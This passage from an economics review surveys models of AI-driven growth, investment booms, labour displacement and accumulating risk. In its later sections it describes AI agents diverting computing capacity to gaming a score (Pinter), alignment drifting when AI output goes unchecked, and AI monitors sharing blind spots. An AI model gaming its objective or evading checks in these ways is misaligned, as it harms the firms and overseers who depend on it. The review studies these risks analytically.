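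A 2% hazard of a 30% loss lowers long-run growth by 0.71 points if saving does not change. The standard utility function makes ψ equal to 1/γ. With γ at 2, extra saving adds 0.43 points, so risk still lowers growth by about 0.28 points. With γ at 4, extra saving adds 0.96 points, so risk raises growth by about 0.25 points. But people are still worse off than they would be without the risk, because they consume less to get the extra growth and still suffer the disasters. A higher growth rate is therefore not enough to show that a risky technology was worth adopting.

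With γ at 3 and ψ at 1.5, by contrast, lower saving adds to the damage, and growth falls by about 1.2 points. It is unclear which case is right, because estimates of ψ range from near zero to 2. Pindyck and Wang inferred a value below 0.5 in their draft but assumed 1.5 in the revision, which reverses the direction of the effect. Barro and colleagues find that only a high ψ can explain why stock markets crash when disasters begin, which is a reason not to rely on precautionary saving to protect growth from instability.

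### Volatility and growth across countries

Another way to study the question is to compare countries with volatile output to countries with steady output. Ramey and Ramey (1995), in *Cross-Country Evidence on the Link Between Volatility and Growth*, did this for 92 countries from 1960 to 1985 and for 24 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1950 to 1988. They measured volatility by the standard deviation of yearly growth in output per person, roughly the size of a typical swing. Volatility could be linked to faster growth through precautionary saving, or because, as Fischer Black argued, countries may have to choose between safe technologies with low returns and risky ones with high returns. It could be linked to slower growth because uncertainty may discourage investment that firms cannot reverse, and because firms that commit to a technology in advance may find that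 they planned for the wrong conditions.

Without controls, each extra point of volatility was associated with 0.154 points less growth a year across the 92 countries. Among the OECD countries, the link was positive but not statistically significant. Ramey and Ramey then controlled for investment, schooling, population growth and initial income, since poorer countries tend to grow faster. This made the link negative in both groups, at −0.211 for the 92 countries and −0.385 for the OECD, though the OECD estimate was borderline significant. A country one standard deviation more volatile than another grew over half a point less per year in the large group and a third of a point less in the OECD.

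They also checked whether some fixed feature of each country, such as its institutions, caused both high volatility and low growth. They used surprises in government spending to track how volatility changed within each country over time, and removed the effects of anything constant within a country or common to all countries in a year. The negative link between volatility and growth remained in the OECD. In the larger group of countries, it was still negative but no longer statistically significant.

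In the illustrative economy, setbacks alone would produce volatility of about 4.5 points at the best AI intensity and 16 points at full use. Volatility was 17.5 points in Iraq, the most volatile of the 92 countries, and 2.6 in the United States. At 4.5 points of volatility, the estimate of −0.211 implies a loss of about 0.9 points a year, compared with 0.56 from the formula. With the larger loss, AI would raise growth by only about 0.2 points at that intensity. The comparison is rough because a correlation between countries need not show what would happen if one country became more volatile.

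Chatterjee and Shukayev (2006) later reproduced the general result in *Are Average Growth Rate and Volatility Related?*, but found that it depended on which countries they included and how they measured growth. Ramey and Ramey averaged changes in the logarithm of output, which gives compound growth. If output rises by 12% one year and falls by 8% the next, average yearly growth is 2% but compound growth is only 1.5%. Volatility therefore lowers the logarithmic measure even when average growth is the same. With other measures, Chatterjee and Shukayev found no significant relationship across either countries or American states. A rough calculation from Ramey and Ramey's country figures suggests that compounding alone could account for about half of the simple estimate of −0.154. That half is a real loss of long-run growth, but the setback formula already counts it, so only the rest could be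 evidence that volatility also slows the underlying trend.

*Volatility and Growth* (Bakas, Chortareas and Magkonis, 2018) combines the results of many studies. On average, they link volatility to slower growth, but the estimates vary widely with the measure of volatility, the control variables, the method and the data. Some studies find the opposite. *Is Volatility Good for Growth?* (Andreou, Pelloni and Sensier) links output volatility to faster growth in the G7 economies, and *Volatility and regional growth in Europe* (Ezcurra and Rios) finds the same for European regions between 1995 and 2008, mainly because of volatility in neighbouring regions.

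Investment's role is also unclear. Ramey and Ramey were surprised to find that controlling for investment hardly changed their results, and that volatile countries did not invest a clearly different share of output. This is evidence against both a strong precautionary-saving effect and the idea that volatility hurts growth mainly by discouraging investment. But *Volatility and the Investment Response* (1996) found that total investment can hide opposite movements. In developing countries, private investment was lower where volatility was higher, while public investment was sometimes higher.

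Imbs, in *Why the link between volatility and growth is both positive and negative*, offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. Volatile countries grow more slowly, but volatile sectors grow faster and attract more investment, as if riskier activities earned higher returns. The harm at the national level comes from the part of volatility that sectors share. By that account, AI projects that fail separately could be a normal part of faster growth, while a fault in one AI system that many industries rely on would be much more likely to slow the whole economy.

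## Can an AI investment boom be fast and fragile at once?

The setback formula treats crises as chance events that arrive at a given rate, but in some recent models the boom itself causes them. In these models, optimistic investors, heavy spending on data centres or the replacement of workers speed up growth but leave the economy vulnerable to a sudden reversal.

### A boom that depends on belief

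People usually argue about whether the high share prices of AI companies reflect real prospects or a bubble. Caballero describes another possibility, in which a bubble pays for capital that stays useful after prices have fallen. Output in his model is

Y = A · Kc^α · N^(1−α), with N = 1 + γKℓ.

Here Kc is conventional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines, and Kℓ is AI capital. N is the effective workforce: human workers (set to 1) plus the equivalent of γ workers for each unit of AI capital. Once AI is worth using, firms add AI labour and conventional capital together, so the return on capital no longer falls as capital accumulates. The return falls again only after AI capital reaches its ceiling.

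AI also changes who receives the income. Workers in the model spend all their wages. The owners of capital, who collect what AI earns, enjoy wealth for its own sake, so they save more as they get richer and accept a lower return. When their wealth W is steady, the yearly return they require is

R = ρ/(1 + θW),

where ρ is their discount rate and θ measures how much they value wealth itself. With ρ at 7% and θ at 1, they require 3.0% when their wealth is 1.3 and 2.6% when it is 1.7.

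The economy is in a steady state when capital earns just enough to cover its wear and the return that owners require. As capital accumulates from a low level, its earnings fall until they only match this cost, and growth stops. But if the economy somehow got well past that point, AI would hold earnings steady while the cost kept falling, so more capital would be worth having until AI reached its ceiling. These two stopping points are the model's two stable steady states, and an unstable tipping point lies between them. Caballero illustrates this with example values that he does not present as estimates. They imply the following:

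| | Low-capital state | High-capital state |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 131 |
| Output | 100 | 110 |
| Wages | 100 | 103 |
| Workers' share of output | 67% | 62% |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The tipping point is a capital stock of about 111. Moving from the low state to the high one is a level effect, because the ceiling on AI capital eventually stops growth.

Investors who judged returns correctly would never start the move to the high-capital state. A high price today makes sense only if capital earns enough at every later date, and no path from the low-capital state to the high one meets that condition. The move therefore requires investors who overestimate returns. They bid up the value of capital, and firms build more when capital is worth more than it costs to build. In the example, a valuation 5% above normal makes capital grow by about 2% a year, enough to reach the tipping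 point in about five and a half years. Owners pay for the construction by consuming less, and at the start their consumption would fall by three quarters. Interest rates rise during the boom and are lower only once the economy has reached the high-capital state.

Investors' optimism fades as the extra profits fail to appear. Investors who initially expect an extra return of x₀ a year expect x₀/(1 + ht) after t years, where h measures how fast they learn. After four years, quick learners (h = 1) who started at 3 percentage points expect only 0.6, while slow learners (h = 0.1) who started at 2 still expect 1.4. The slow learners may therefore finish a build-out that the quick learners abandon, even though they started out less optimistic.

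If investors lose confidence too early, share prices crash. Firms then invest too little to replace worn-out capital, and the economy returns to the low-capital state. Once there is enough capital, investors have good reason to keep it even without illusions, so prices fall gradually while capital keeps growing. Prices return to normal in both cases, so a fall in AI share prices alone would not show that the boom had failed.

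Owners of capital bear the loss. They paid for the build-out at prices that could not last, and if they were extremely optimistic, they lose more than they gain from reaching the high-capital state. Wages never drop below their starting level, even after a crash, because capital never drops below its starting level. But this protection assumes that everyone who wants a job has one and that workers own no shares, which is true of few real economies. In a real crash, some workers would probably lose their jobs and part of their pension savings.

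The boom can leave a permanent gain only because richer owners accept lower returns. If they don't (θ = 0), the economy has one steady state and returns to it after every boom. Even with θ at 1, the example works only within a narrow range of productivity, A. Raising A by 2% removes the low-capital state, so the economy would reach the high-capital state without any speculation. Lowering A by 3% removes the high-capital state, so the economy would return to the low one after every boom. Other parameter values may give a wider range, but nobody has yet estimated whether a real economy falls inside it.

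In January 2026, Caballero had reached a different conclusion from much the same model. In that version, rational investors can take the economy to the high-capital state as long as they all expect the boom to continue. High prices are then justified, and a crash is a self-fulfilling loss of confidence. In the June version, the high prices are a mistake and a correction is certain. Both versions use the same production function, so the disagreement comes from how owners save and how investors form their beliefs. In practice, keeping confidence up could prevent a crash in the January version, but in the June version it can only delay the correction while more capital is installed.

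### What technology companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to infer from companies' spending how much they expect from AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Based mostly on the companies' own forecasts, Wachter and Wachter expect $755 billion in 2026. They estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

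In their model, the AI sector occasionally has a productivity boom, which multiplies its productivity by a factor B. The best amount of AI capital then rises by the same factor. AI capital wears out at 25% a year, so the $155 billion invested in 2022 would have maintained a stock of $620 billion. Investment from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. This has to replace a year's wear on the old stock, expand the stock by the factor B, and then replace three years' wear on the larger stock:

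2,452 = 620 · (0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75B).

The spending pays off only if a boom has already raised the AI sector's productivity by a factor of about 2.7, the solution for B. Productivity statistics do not yet show such an increase.

Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty.

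| Further booms | Probability | Gain in GDP from AI by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

They put the chance of a boom after 2030 at 4% a year, which they infer from American share prices. The AI sector then grows by an average of 6.8% a year, and the whole economy eventually does too, because the AI sector comes to dominate it. As with setbacks, the typical long-run rate is lower than the average. It is 4% times the logarithm of 2.7, or about 4.0% a year. In 44% of their simulations, no boom happens between 2030 and 2050.

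They warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in line with spending, although their model contains no debt or default. Its numbers still illustrate the danger. With a required return of 15% and yearly wear of 25%, each $100 of AI capital has to earn $40 a year. If companies multiplied their capital by 2.7 and productivity did not rise, diminishing returns would cut those earnings to about $21, less than the $25 lost to wear. Productivity would have to rise by about a third just to cover the wear, with nothing left for lenders and shareholders.

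Investment could also collapse after a genuine boom. Companies spend heavily while they expand their capital, but afterwards they only need to replace what wears out. If no further boom comes, yearly AI investment settles about 60% below its 2027 level, a drop equal to roughly 2% of American GDP (though some of this spending is abroad). Wachter and Wachter assume that wages and finance adjust smoothly, so the drop causes no recession in their model, but it might cause one in an economy that adjusts slowly.

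They compare the AI build-out to American railways, which grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Output per person rose 2.8 times between 1850 and 1910. Owners eventually abandoned about 63% of the track, but only decades later, when cars and motorways had replaced many trains. The comparison is less reassuring about a failed AI boom, because track lasts much longer than computer chips. If companies stopped investing, about two thirds of their AI capital would be gone within four years. The short life of chips also weakens Caballero's mechanism. A fall in interest rates from 3.0% to 2.6% cuts the yearly cost of holding capital by about 6% if the capital wears out at 5% a year, as in his example, but by less than 2% if it wears out at 25% a year.

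The growth estimates depend on the assumption that companies are, on the whole, spending wisely. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be too optimistic, as they were in the late 1990s when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable. Companies may also overinvest because each hopes to win most of the market. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation assuming that each company expects to be the only survivor, the required productivity gain is 2.0 times for Amazon and 6.1 times for Oracle, so competition alone does not explain the spending. Shared optimism is harder to rule out. The investors Caballero describes would also spend heavily and pay high share prices, but they would be wrong about the returns. Data on investment and share prices therefore cannot show whether a productivity boom has happened or investors only believe it has.

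A failed boom would do more damage if its losses spread through the financial system. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, thinks AI-driven spending is fragile but sees little evidence that the way companies finance it would amplify a fall across the economy. He thinks rising share prices, which make households feel richer and spend more, have so far supported the economy more than AI investment has, and that this support is even less secure.

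### AI that learns from the workers it replaces

Growth can also depend on beliefs through hiring decisions. Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, assume that AI improves by learning from the people who use it at work, and that its capability decays as errors appear. If H is the share of people with jobs, μ the speed of learning and δ the rate of decay, AI capability grows at the rate

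μH − δ.

More capable AI makes workers more productive, but it also gives firms more chances to replace them. A firm replaces a worker when doing so is worth more than what the two of them would gain by staying together. The economy can end up in one of three equilibria:

- **No AI:** Too few people work with AI to offset its decay, so it fades away.
- **Some AI:** Firms replace workers until AI learns only as fast as it decays. Employment settles at δ/μ and growth stops.
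- **Unbounded AI:** Productivity rises so fast that firms prefer to keep their workers. AI improves for ever, and growth never stops.

In the some-AI equilibrium, better AI lowers employment. If AI decays at 45% a year and would learn at 60% a year at full employment, employment settles at 75%. If learning speeds up to 65%, employment falls to 69%, because learning from fewer workers is now enough to offset the decay.

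When Wang and Wong fit the model to American data, only the some-AI equilibrium is possible. Productivity rises by 366% and employment falls by 23%, with about half of the job losses in the first five years. Output still more than doubles, and people who keep their jobs earn more. Those who lose their jobs are harmed, and GDP figures alone would not show this.

If replacing workers costs somewhat more, or firms have more bargaining power over wages, the economy can reach either the some-AI or the unbounded-AI equilibrium from the same starting point. Firms that expect rapid productivity growth keep their workers, and AI learns from them, which produces the expected growth. If firms expect slow growth, they replace workers, so AI learns less and growth is slow. In this model, unlike Caballero's, beliefs can determine the long-run growth rate.

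The model can also produce repeated booms and busts, like the populations of a predator and its prey. When employment is high, AI learns quickly and soon replaces workers faster than they find new jobs. As employment falls, AI has fewer people to learn from and loses capability, so employment recovers and the cycle repeats, smaller each time. Such cycles look unlikely in practice, at least when the model treats the chance of finding a job as fixed. In the paper's calibration, AI loses half its capability in 18 months if it learns nothing new. With that rate of decay and a 23% fall in employment, cycles occur only if unemployed people take more than three years on average to find work. Most Americans find work much sooner. In a fuller version of the model, where hiring responds to AI, cycles are possible under other conditions.

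All of this depends on Wang and Wong's assumption that AI needs employed people to learn from, which makes growth fragile but also limits job losses. Developers already train models on computer-generated data and on problems whose answers a program can check, with no employees involved. If AI could keep improving that way, job losses would no longer slow it down, and employment could keep falling for as long as firms found it profitable to replace people.

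### When lost wages reduce demand

In Wang and Wong's model, firms can sell everything they produce. But if people who lose their jobs spend less, firms may sell less and cut more jobs. In March 2026, Chen modelled this as a "displacement spiral" and used the term "Ghost GDP" for output that counts in GDP but gives little income to the people who would spend it.

The danger of such a spiral depends on how much further spending is lost for each dollar that people stop spending. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that automation moves 5% of national income from workers, who spend 90 cents of each dollar, to owners, who spend 40 cents. Total spending first falls by 2.5% of national income. If each dollar of lost spending leads to further job cuts that reduce spending by another 50 cents, the total fall is 5%. If the further loss is 80 cents, the total is 12.5%, and at a dollar or more the fall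 has no limit.

The December version of Chen's paper, Meng and Chen (2026), *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, drops the demand model and instead examines the studies that find no clear effect of AI on jobs. Meng and Chen calculate that if employers had turned all the working time that AI saves into job cuts, the fall in employment would have been 0.36 on their scale, which relates employment in an occupation to the time its workers spend using AI. When they redo one of the best-known comparisons, the data are consistent with an effect of up to 0.39, so that comparison cannot rule out even this extreme case. It does not show that the losses happened either, and the new version does not test whether job losses reduce demand.

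Firms might keep automating even if they knew it was hurting demand. Falk and Tsoukalas argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that each firm keeps all the savings from replacing a worker but bears only a small part of the lost demand. Suppose replacing a worker saves a firm $20,000 a year, while the worker's lower spending costs all firms together $30,000 in profit. If there are 100 equal firms, the one that automates bears only $300 of that cost, so it goes ahead. When every firm does the same, they all end up poorer. In their model, more competition makes the problem worse, and only a tax on automation solves it, not lower wages or a universal basic income.

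The strength of this effect depends on where the saved money goes. Capital Economics, a research consultancy, points out that when AI replaces intermediaries such as travel agencies, customers save the money those firms lose and can spend it elsewhere. Owners can also invest their extra profits in new capital. Caballero's boom relies on this investment, since the shift of income to people who save more funds the high-capital economy. The same shift can therefore finance growth or weaken demand, depending on whether investment rises by as much as consumption falls.

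Lower interest rates would normally help to close any gap by encouraging people to borrow, invest and spend. In Caballero's example, a fall to 2.6% is enough. The economists Fornaro and Wolf warn that AI could weaken demand so much that the required rate falls below zero, where central banks have little room to cut further. They suggest that governments could then support demand by subsidising employment and cutting taxes on labour, which would make it cheaper for firms to keep workers and also support workers' incomes.

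## How does risk build up as an economy relies more on AI?

In several models from 2026, ordinary use of AI adds to a stock of risk every year. This danger is harder to see than an investment boom, which shows up in share prices and construction, because output stays high while the risk builds. The stock may consist of lost skill, unchecked work, misused computing capacity or dependence on the same software. The losses are mostly partial, unlike in other models where the risk of extinction grows with output.

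### Reliance that compounds

Besides losing skill, people in Meng's model run up what Meng calls cognitive debt, meaning work that they produced with AI and could not reproduce, check or correct on their own. Debt b changes from one period to the next according to

b(next) = (1 + r)b + d(a) − ρx.

New debt, d(a), rises at an increasing rate with AI intensity a. Deliberate practice x reduces debt, with effectiveness ρ. Existing debt also grows at an interest rate r, because gaps in understanding make further gaps more likely. Debt does no harm in normal times, but in a crisis, such as an AI outage or a problem that AI gets wrong, output falls in proportion to the debt.

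The probability of a crisis depends on Ω, the ratio of debt to skill:

π = 1 − e^(−hMΩⁿ).

M measures how much a few providers dominate the AI market, and h and n are constants. People in the model cannot observe Ω, so they judge the risk by how often crises have happened. Each calm year lowers their estimate, and they use more AI. Debt then grows relative to skill, and the true risk rises while the perceived risk falls. Meng takes this idea from the economist Hyman Minsky, who studied how calm periods make a financial system fragile.

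Take again the economy that hands half of its mental work to AI, so that skill drifts from 1 towards 0.5. Suppose that people also add 0.02 of debt a year at 10% interest, do no practice, and keep their AI use constant. The crisis probability is 1 − e^(−0.1Ω²). People start out expecting a 10% chance of a crisis each year, and lower their estimate by a tenth after each calm year. (All these numbers are made up.)

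| Year | Output | Debt relative to skill | Perceived yearly risk | True yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.28 | 0.40 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| 15 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 2.1% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 1.09 | 1.69 | 1.2% | 25% |

People overestimate the risk until year 12 and underestimate it from then on. The economy has a 41% chance of reaching year 20 without a crisis. If practice can reduce debt by at most 0.05 a year, it can no longer keep debt from growing once debt passes 0.3, because interest and new borrowing together add more than 0.05 a year. Debt passes 0.3 in year 10, when people still overestimate the risk. Giving up AI altogether would still let practice reduce the debt until year 14, when interest alone exceeds 0.05.

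In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without a disaster are a reason to think the technology is safer, because using it does not change whether it can cause one. In Meng's model, such years mislead people because the risk depends on how much they have relied on AI. Meng acknowledges that the gap between perceived and true risk arises because people overlook this dependence. If they understood it, a decade without a disaster would reassure them less. The result also depends on practice staying low. Meng's proof that debt outgrows skill leaves practice out of the equations, although people in the model choose to do some.

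Each crisis can make the economy more dependent on AI rather than less. If workers' own skills have declined and they have to meet a fixed output target, the quickest way to meet it may be to use even more AI.

People in the model bear some of the harm from their own debt, so they show some restraint, but they still use more AI than a social planner would choose. Meng's corrective tax on AI use has three parts. The first charges users for raising the chance of a crisis that hits everyone. The second reflects how skilled people benefit others by catching errors in shared knowledge and training the next generation. The third addresses competition between workers, because when one person produces more with AI, employers judge everyone else by a higher standard. The tax should rise during calm periods, when debt is building.

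The arms-race part has the weakest support. Everyone produces the same amount in equilibrium, so nobody falls below the standard, and the planner's objective omits the penalty for doing so. Meng also assumes every parameter value. The main simulation combines 10% interest with a discount factor of 0.95, which violates the paper's condition that the discount factor times (1 + r) must be below 1. The simulation can illustrate the direction of the effect but not its size or timing.

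### When lost skill does not come back

Skill in Meng's equation always begins to recover when people return to unaided work. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes conditions under which it would not. Adaptive capacity z, between 0 and 1, is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People maintain it through exploration s, which means diagnosing problems, trying alternatives and correcting mistakes. It changes at the rate

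ηszⁿ(1 − z) − μ(1 − s)z, with n above 1.

The first term is learning, with speed η, and the second is decay, with speed μ. Because n is above 1, learning becomes very slow when capacity is low. A profession that has lost its mentors and working routines learns much less from an hour of practice than one that still has them.

AI reduces exploration when it supplies finished answers. In Battu's example, s = 0.85 − 0.6a, n is 2, and learning is four times as fast as decay (η = 4, μ = 1). Solving for the points where capacity stops changing gives:

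| AI intensity a | Capacity that the economy can sustain | Capacity below which it collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | none | always collapses |

The two levels meet at an AI intensity of about 0.583. Above that intensity, capacity falls towards zero from any starting level. When AI intensity is just above the threshold, capacity falls very slowly around 0.5, so people could easily mistake the early part of a collapse for a new stable level.

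Cutting AI use back to its old level may not undo the damage. Battu stresses this result, but in the example, stopping AI use entirely lets any economy recover if its capacity is still above 0.05. Partial cuts are more likely to fail. An economy with a capacity of 0.2 would recover if it cut AI intensity to 0.25, but not if it cut only to 0.5. Below the relevant threshold, recovery requires rebuilding skill directly, for instance through apprenticeships and protected practice.

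Low capacity does little harm while work stays familiar, but it matters when conditions change and people have to abandon a routine that used to work well. In Battu's model, the rate at which they do so is roughly proportional to e^(−B/z), where z is capacity and B is the size of the obstacle. With B at 2, a fall in capacity from 0.95 to 0.71 halves the rate, and a fall from 0.95 to 0.3 cuts it by a factor of almost 100.

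Private users ignore most of this future value. In Battu's example, they give it about 6% of the weight that society does. Society would do best with an AI intensity of about 0.47, but private users would choose full use, far past the threshold.

None of these numbers comes from data, and the threshold depends on the assumption about n. If n were below 1, capacity would recover smoothly. AI could also build capacity rather than erode it. A system that asks users for their own diagnosis first, or gives them competing explanations to test, could increase exploration. Battu proposes giving teams the same AI through different interfaces, then taking it away and setting them unfamiliar problems. Varying how long the teams had used the AI would help to show whether a threshold exists.

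### Output that nobody has checked

Skilled people are also the ones who check what AI produces. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking, not intelligence, will become the main limit on growth. Running AI gets cheaper as computing power grows, but checking its work still takes human time and experience. The stock of expertise S changes at the rate

δE^γ(W + σP)^(1−γ) − dS,

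where E is time spent studying, W is time spent on routine work, and P is simulated practice, which is worth a fraction σ of real work. Expertise fades at rate d. The exponent γ is the importance of study. If study and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5), automating three quarters of the routine work eventually halves expertise. If all routine work disappears and nothing replaces it, expertise falls to zero however much people study. This is the danger in automating junior jobs, since firms save money now and later find that they have too few senior staff to check the machines.

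Firms also have too little reason to check AI work. In a made-up example, each batch has a 1% chance of an error that costs the firm $6,000 and other people $14,000. A proper check costs $100 but saves the firm only $60 on average, so the firm skips it, even though it would save society $200. Each unchecked batch therefore adds $200 of expected losses that don't appear in any accounts, and a million batches add $200 million. In the model, the cost of a human check is inversely proportional to expertise. If expertise halves, the same check costs $200, and even society would only break even on it.

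Catalini and colleagues also treat alignment, the degree to which AI does what people intend, as a stock that needs maintenance. It changes at the rate

F − η·gap.

Alignment declines once the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to verify exceeds F/η. Here F combines safety research with the human values that AI picks up from its training data, and η is how fast AI drifts from human intentions when nobody checks it. If AI's abilities double and people's ability to check them stays the same, the gap more than doubles, so safety work that was sufficient before may no longer be.

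Using AI to check AI leaves more errors than a firm expects if the two systems share blind spots. If 5% of AI's answers are wrong and a checker catches 90% of errors, 0.5% of answers remain wrong. But if shared blind spots prevent the checker from detecting half of the errors, and it catches 90% of the rest, 2.75% of answers remain wrong. That is more than five times as many, and the firm still believes the figure is 0.5%. Catalini and colleagues assume that these shared errors greatly speed up drift, but they do not measure by how much. The problem is smaller where an ordinary program can test the answer, because such a program does not share the AI's blind spots.

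### Failures that happen together

Shared blind spots matter even more when thousands of firms build on the same AI model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, write the loss from one AI agent as

loss = shared shock + the agent's own error.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail in a typical year, and the average in the worst 1% of years is about 19. If all the firms depend on one model and fail only when it does, all 1,000 fail in about one year in 100 and none fail in the other years. The expected number of failures is ten a year in both cases. Adding more firms makes the share that fail each year more predictable in the first case but not in the second.

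Simultaneous failures lower long-run growth much more than independent ones when each failure destroys most of the output that depends on the AI model. By the setback formula, if each firm has a 2% yearly chance of permanently losing 30% of its output, independent failures lower growth by 0.60 percentage points and simultaneous ones by slightly more, 0.71. If each failure destroys 90% of output, independent failures lower growth by 1.8 points and simultaneous ones by 4.6.

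Failures can also spread from one agent to another. Let each agent have connections to c others on average, and let a fault pass along each connection with probability q. The outcome depends on

β = cq,

the average number of agents to which one faulty agent passes the fault. When β is below 1, the fault dies out. It reaches about five agents in total if β is 0.8 and ten if β is 0.9. When β is above 1, a single fault can reach a large share S of all agents, which solves

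S = 1 − e^(−βS).

S is 31% when β is 1.2 and 80% when β is 2.

Nagaraj and Lee's threshold describes a network at one moment and doesn't model how the network changes over time, but a growing network can cross it. If each agent connects to 1% of all the others and a fault passes along one connection in ten, the threshold is 1,000 agents. With 900 agents, a typical fault reaches about ten of them, but with 1,200 it can reach almost 400. The individual agents are the same in both cases, so a record of small, contained incidents would give little warning of a large one.

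Dividing the network into separate segments limits the damage from a problem that starts in one place, but not from an attacker who strikes every segment at once. Agents that read one another's messages can also spread a mistake by persuasion, without any technical fault. Nagaraj and Lee add the technical and persuasive routes of spread together. A network with a technical β of 0.8 looks safe on that measure alone, but if persuasion contributes another 0.4, its true β is 1.2.

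Using many different models does not remove all shared risk, because agents can still imitate one another. Suppose agents give other agents' behaviour a weight of 0.2 in normal times and 0.6 under stress. Average losses are then 1.25 times their no-imitation level in normal times and 2.5 times that level under stress, even if every agent runs a different model. Losses double under stress because all the agents imitate one another more at the same time.

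A firm that chooses the most popular model considers its own risk of failure but not that its choice makes firms more likely to fail at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee find that firms also spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall is larger for firms whose failures would spread further. They assume that no review can stop an irreversible action in time, so they argue that monitoring cannot lower the shared risk of irreversible harm and that the only ways to lower it are to remove dangerous abilities in advance or rely less on a common model. All of their numbers are illustrative, and they say the main unsolved problem is estimating the real ones.

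### AI capacity that serves the wrong goal

The stock that creates risk can also be AI capacity itself. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. An agent's objective combines the firm's profit with a score that the owner does not care about, such as passing a test without doing the job that the test was meant to measure. The agent therefore diverts some capacity from useful work to raising its score. If X is the total capacity diverted across the economy, the probability of a loss that hits every firm is

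q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is.

When agents divert more capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes useful work more profitable and diversion less attractive. But a higher risk of a common loss makes diversion more attractive, because a loss destroys profits and leaves the agent's score untouched. In Pinter's main example, agents divert about 3% of existing capacity. They would divert about 10% of any new capacity, and about 23% once the extra risk has made useful work less rewarding, so risk rises faster than capacity.

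The same example has a second stable outcome in which agents divert 87% of capacity and a loss is almost certain. If the weight on the score rises by 18%, only the bad outcome remains. The weight would have to be cut by 27% to rule out the bad outcome. These results depend on the extreme assumption that a common loss destroys 99% of output. When losses are smaller or diversion is less dangerous, there is only one outcome.

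In a version with saving, this year's income pays for next year's AI capacity:

A(next) = saving rate × output left after any loss.

Suppose a loss destroys 20% of income. Capacity is 20% lower in the next period, which makes useful AI scarcer and more valuable, so agents divert less capacity. The yearly probability of another loss falls from 4.88% to 2.97%, which implies, by the formula for q, that diverted capacity has fallen by about 40%. As saving rebuilds capacity, the probability rises again.

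A crisis in Pinter's model thus makes the economy safer for a while by removing some of the AI. In Meng's model, a crisis can make people more dependent on AI, because it comes when they have less skill but the same targets to meet. The effect in Pinter's model is larger than it would be in practice, because all AI capacity in the model wears out every period. If 25% wore out each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, a 20% cut in one year's investment would lower capacity by only 5%.

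In the one-sector model, adding capacity raises diversion. But if capacity stays fixed and AI takes over enough tasks to lower labour's share of income from 65% to 55%, diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a loss falls from 5.5% to 3.2%. Diversion falls because useful work becomes more rewarding when AI can do more of it.

Investors in AI capacity take wages and the common risk as given. They ignore that their combined spending increases the risk for every firm and raises wages, which makes useful work less profitable for agents everywhere. In the one-sector model, a small coordinated cut in capacity would make people better off. With two sectors, such a cut can make people worse off, because cheap output from one sector can make useful work in the other more valuable. Pinter leaves open whether investment is excessive in the version with saving.

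Because data were lacking, Pinter asked four AI language models for plausible parameter values, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3% a year. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply chances of about 68% and 83%. These answers show which values would be worrying, but they are not estimates of real behaviour.

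### A stock that people can measure

Greenhouse gases also accumulate while output grows, and scientists can measure them. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. Yearly emissions before any climate policy are

E = (1 − v)(σK + σ_AI·K_AI),

where K is ordinary capital, K_AI is AI capital, and each σ is the emissions per unit of that capital. The fraction v is what AI saves by making other activities cleaner. Temperature depends on the whole history of emissions, so slowing them does not undo past warming.

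Ye and colleagues compare two futures with weak climate policy. If AI resembles earlier information technology, growth in income per person settles at about 2.1% a year and AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100. If it resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1% and AI adds 0.8°C, bringing total warming to 4.2°C. In the first future, AI's computing adds 9.9 billion tonnes to emissions in 2100, and faster growth across the economy adds 12.8 billion. In the second, computing adds about twice as much as the rest of the economy. In both futures, the emissions AI saves elsewhere offset only part of the increase.

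The resulting climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first future and a quarter in the second. The calculation includes no tipping point, but each extra degree of warming does more damage than the last. With the best carbon tax, the costs cancel only about 4% and 1% of the gains, respectively. Limiting warming to 2°C also raises the best rate of AI investment in 2100, from 3.3% to 3.7% of output in the slower future and from 5.1% to 12.7% in the faster one, because AI adds more to a less damaged economy.

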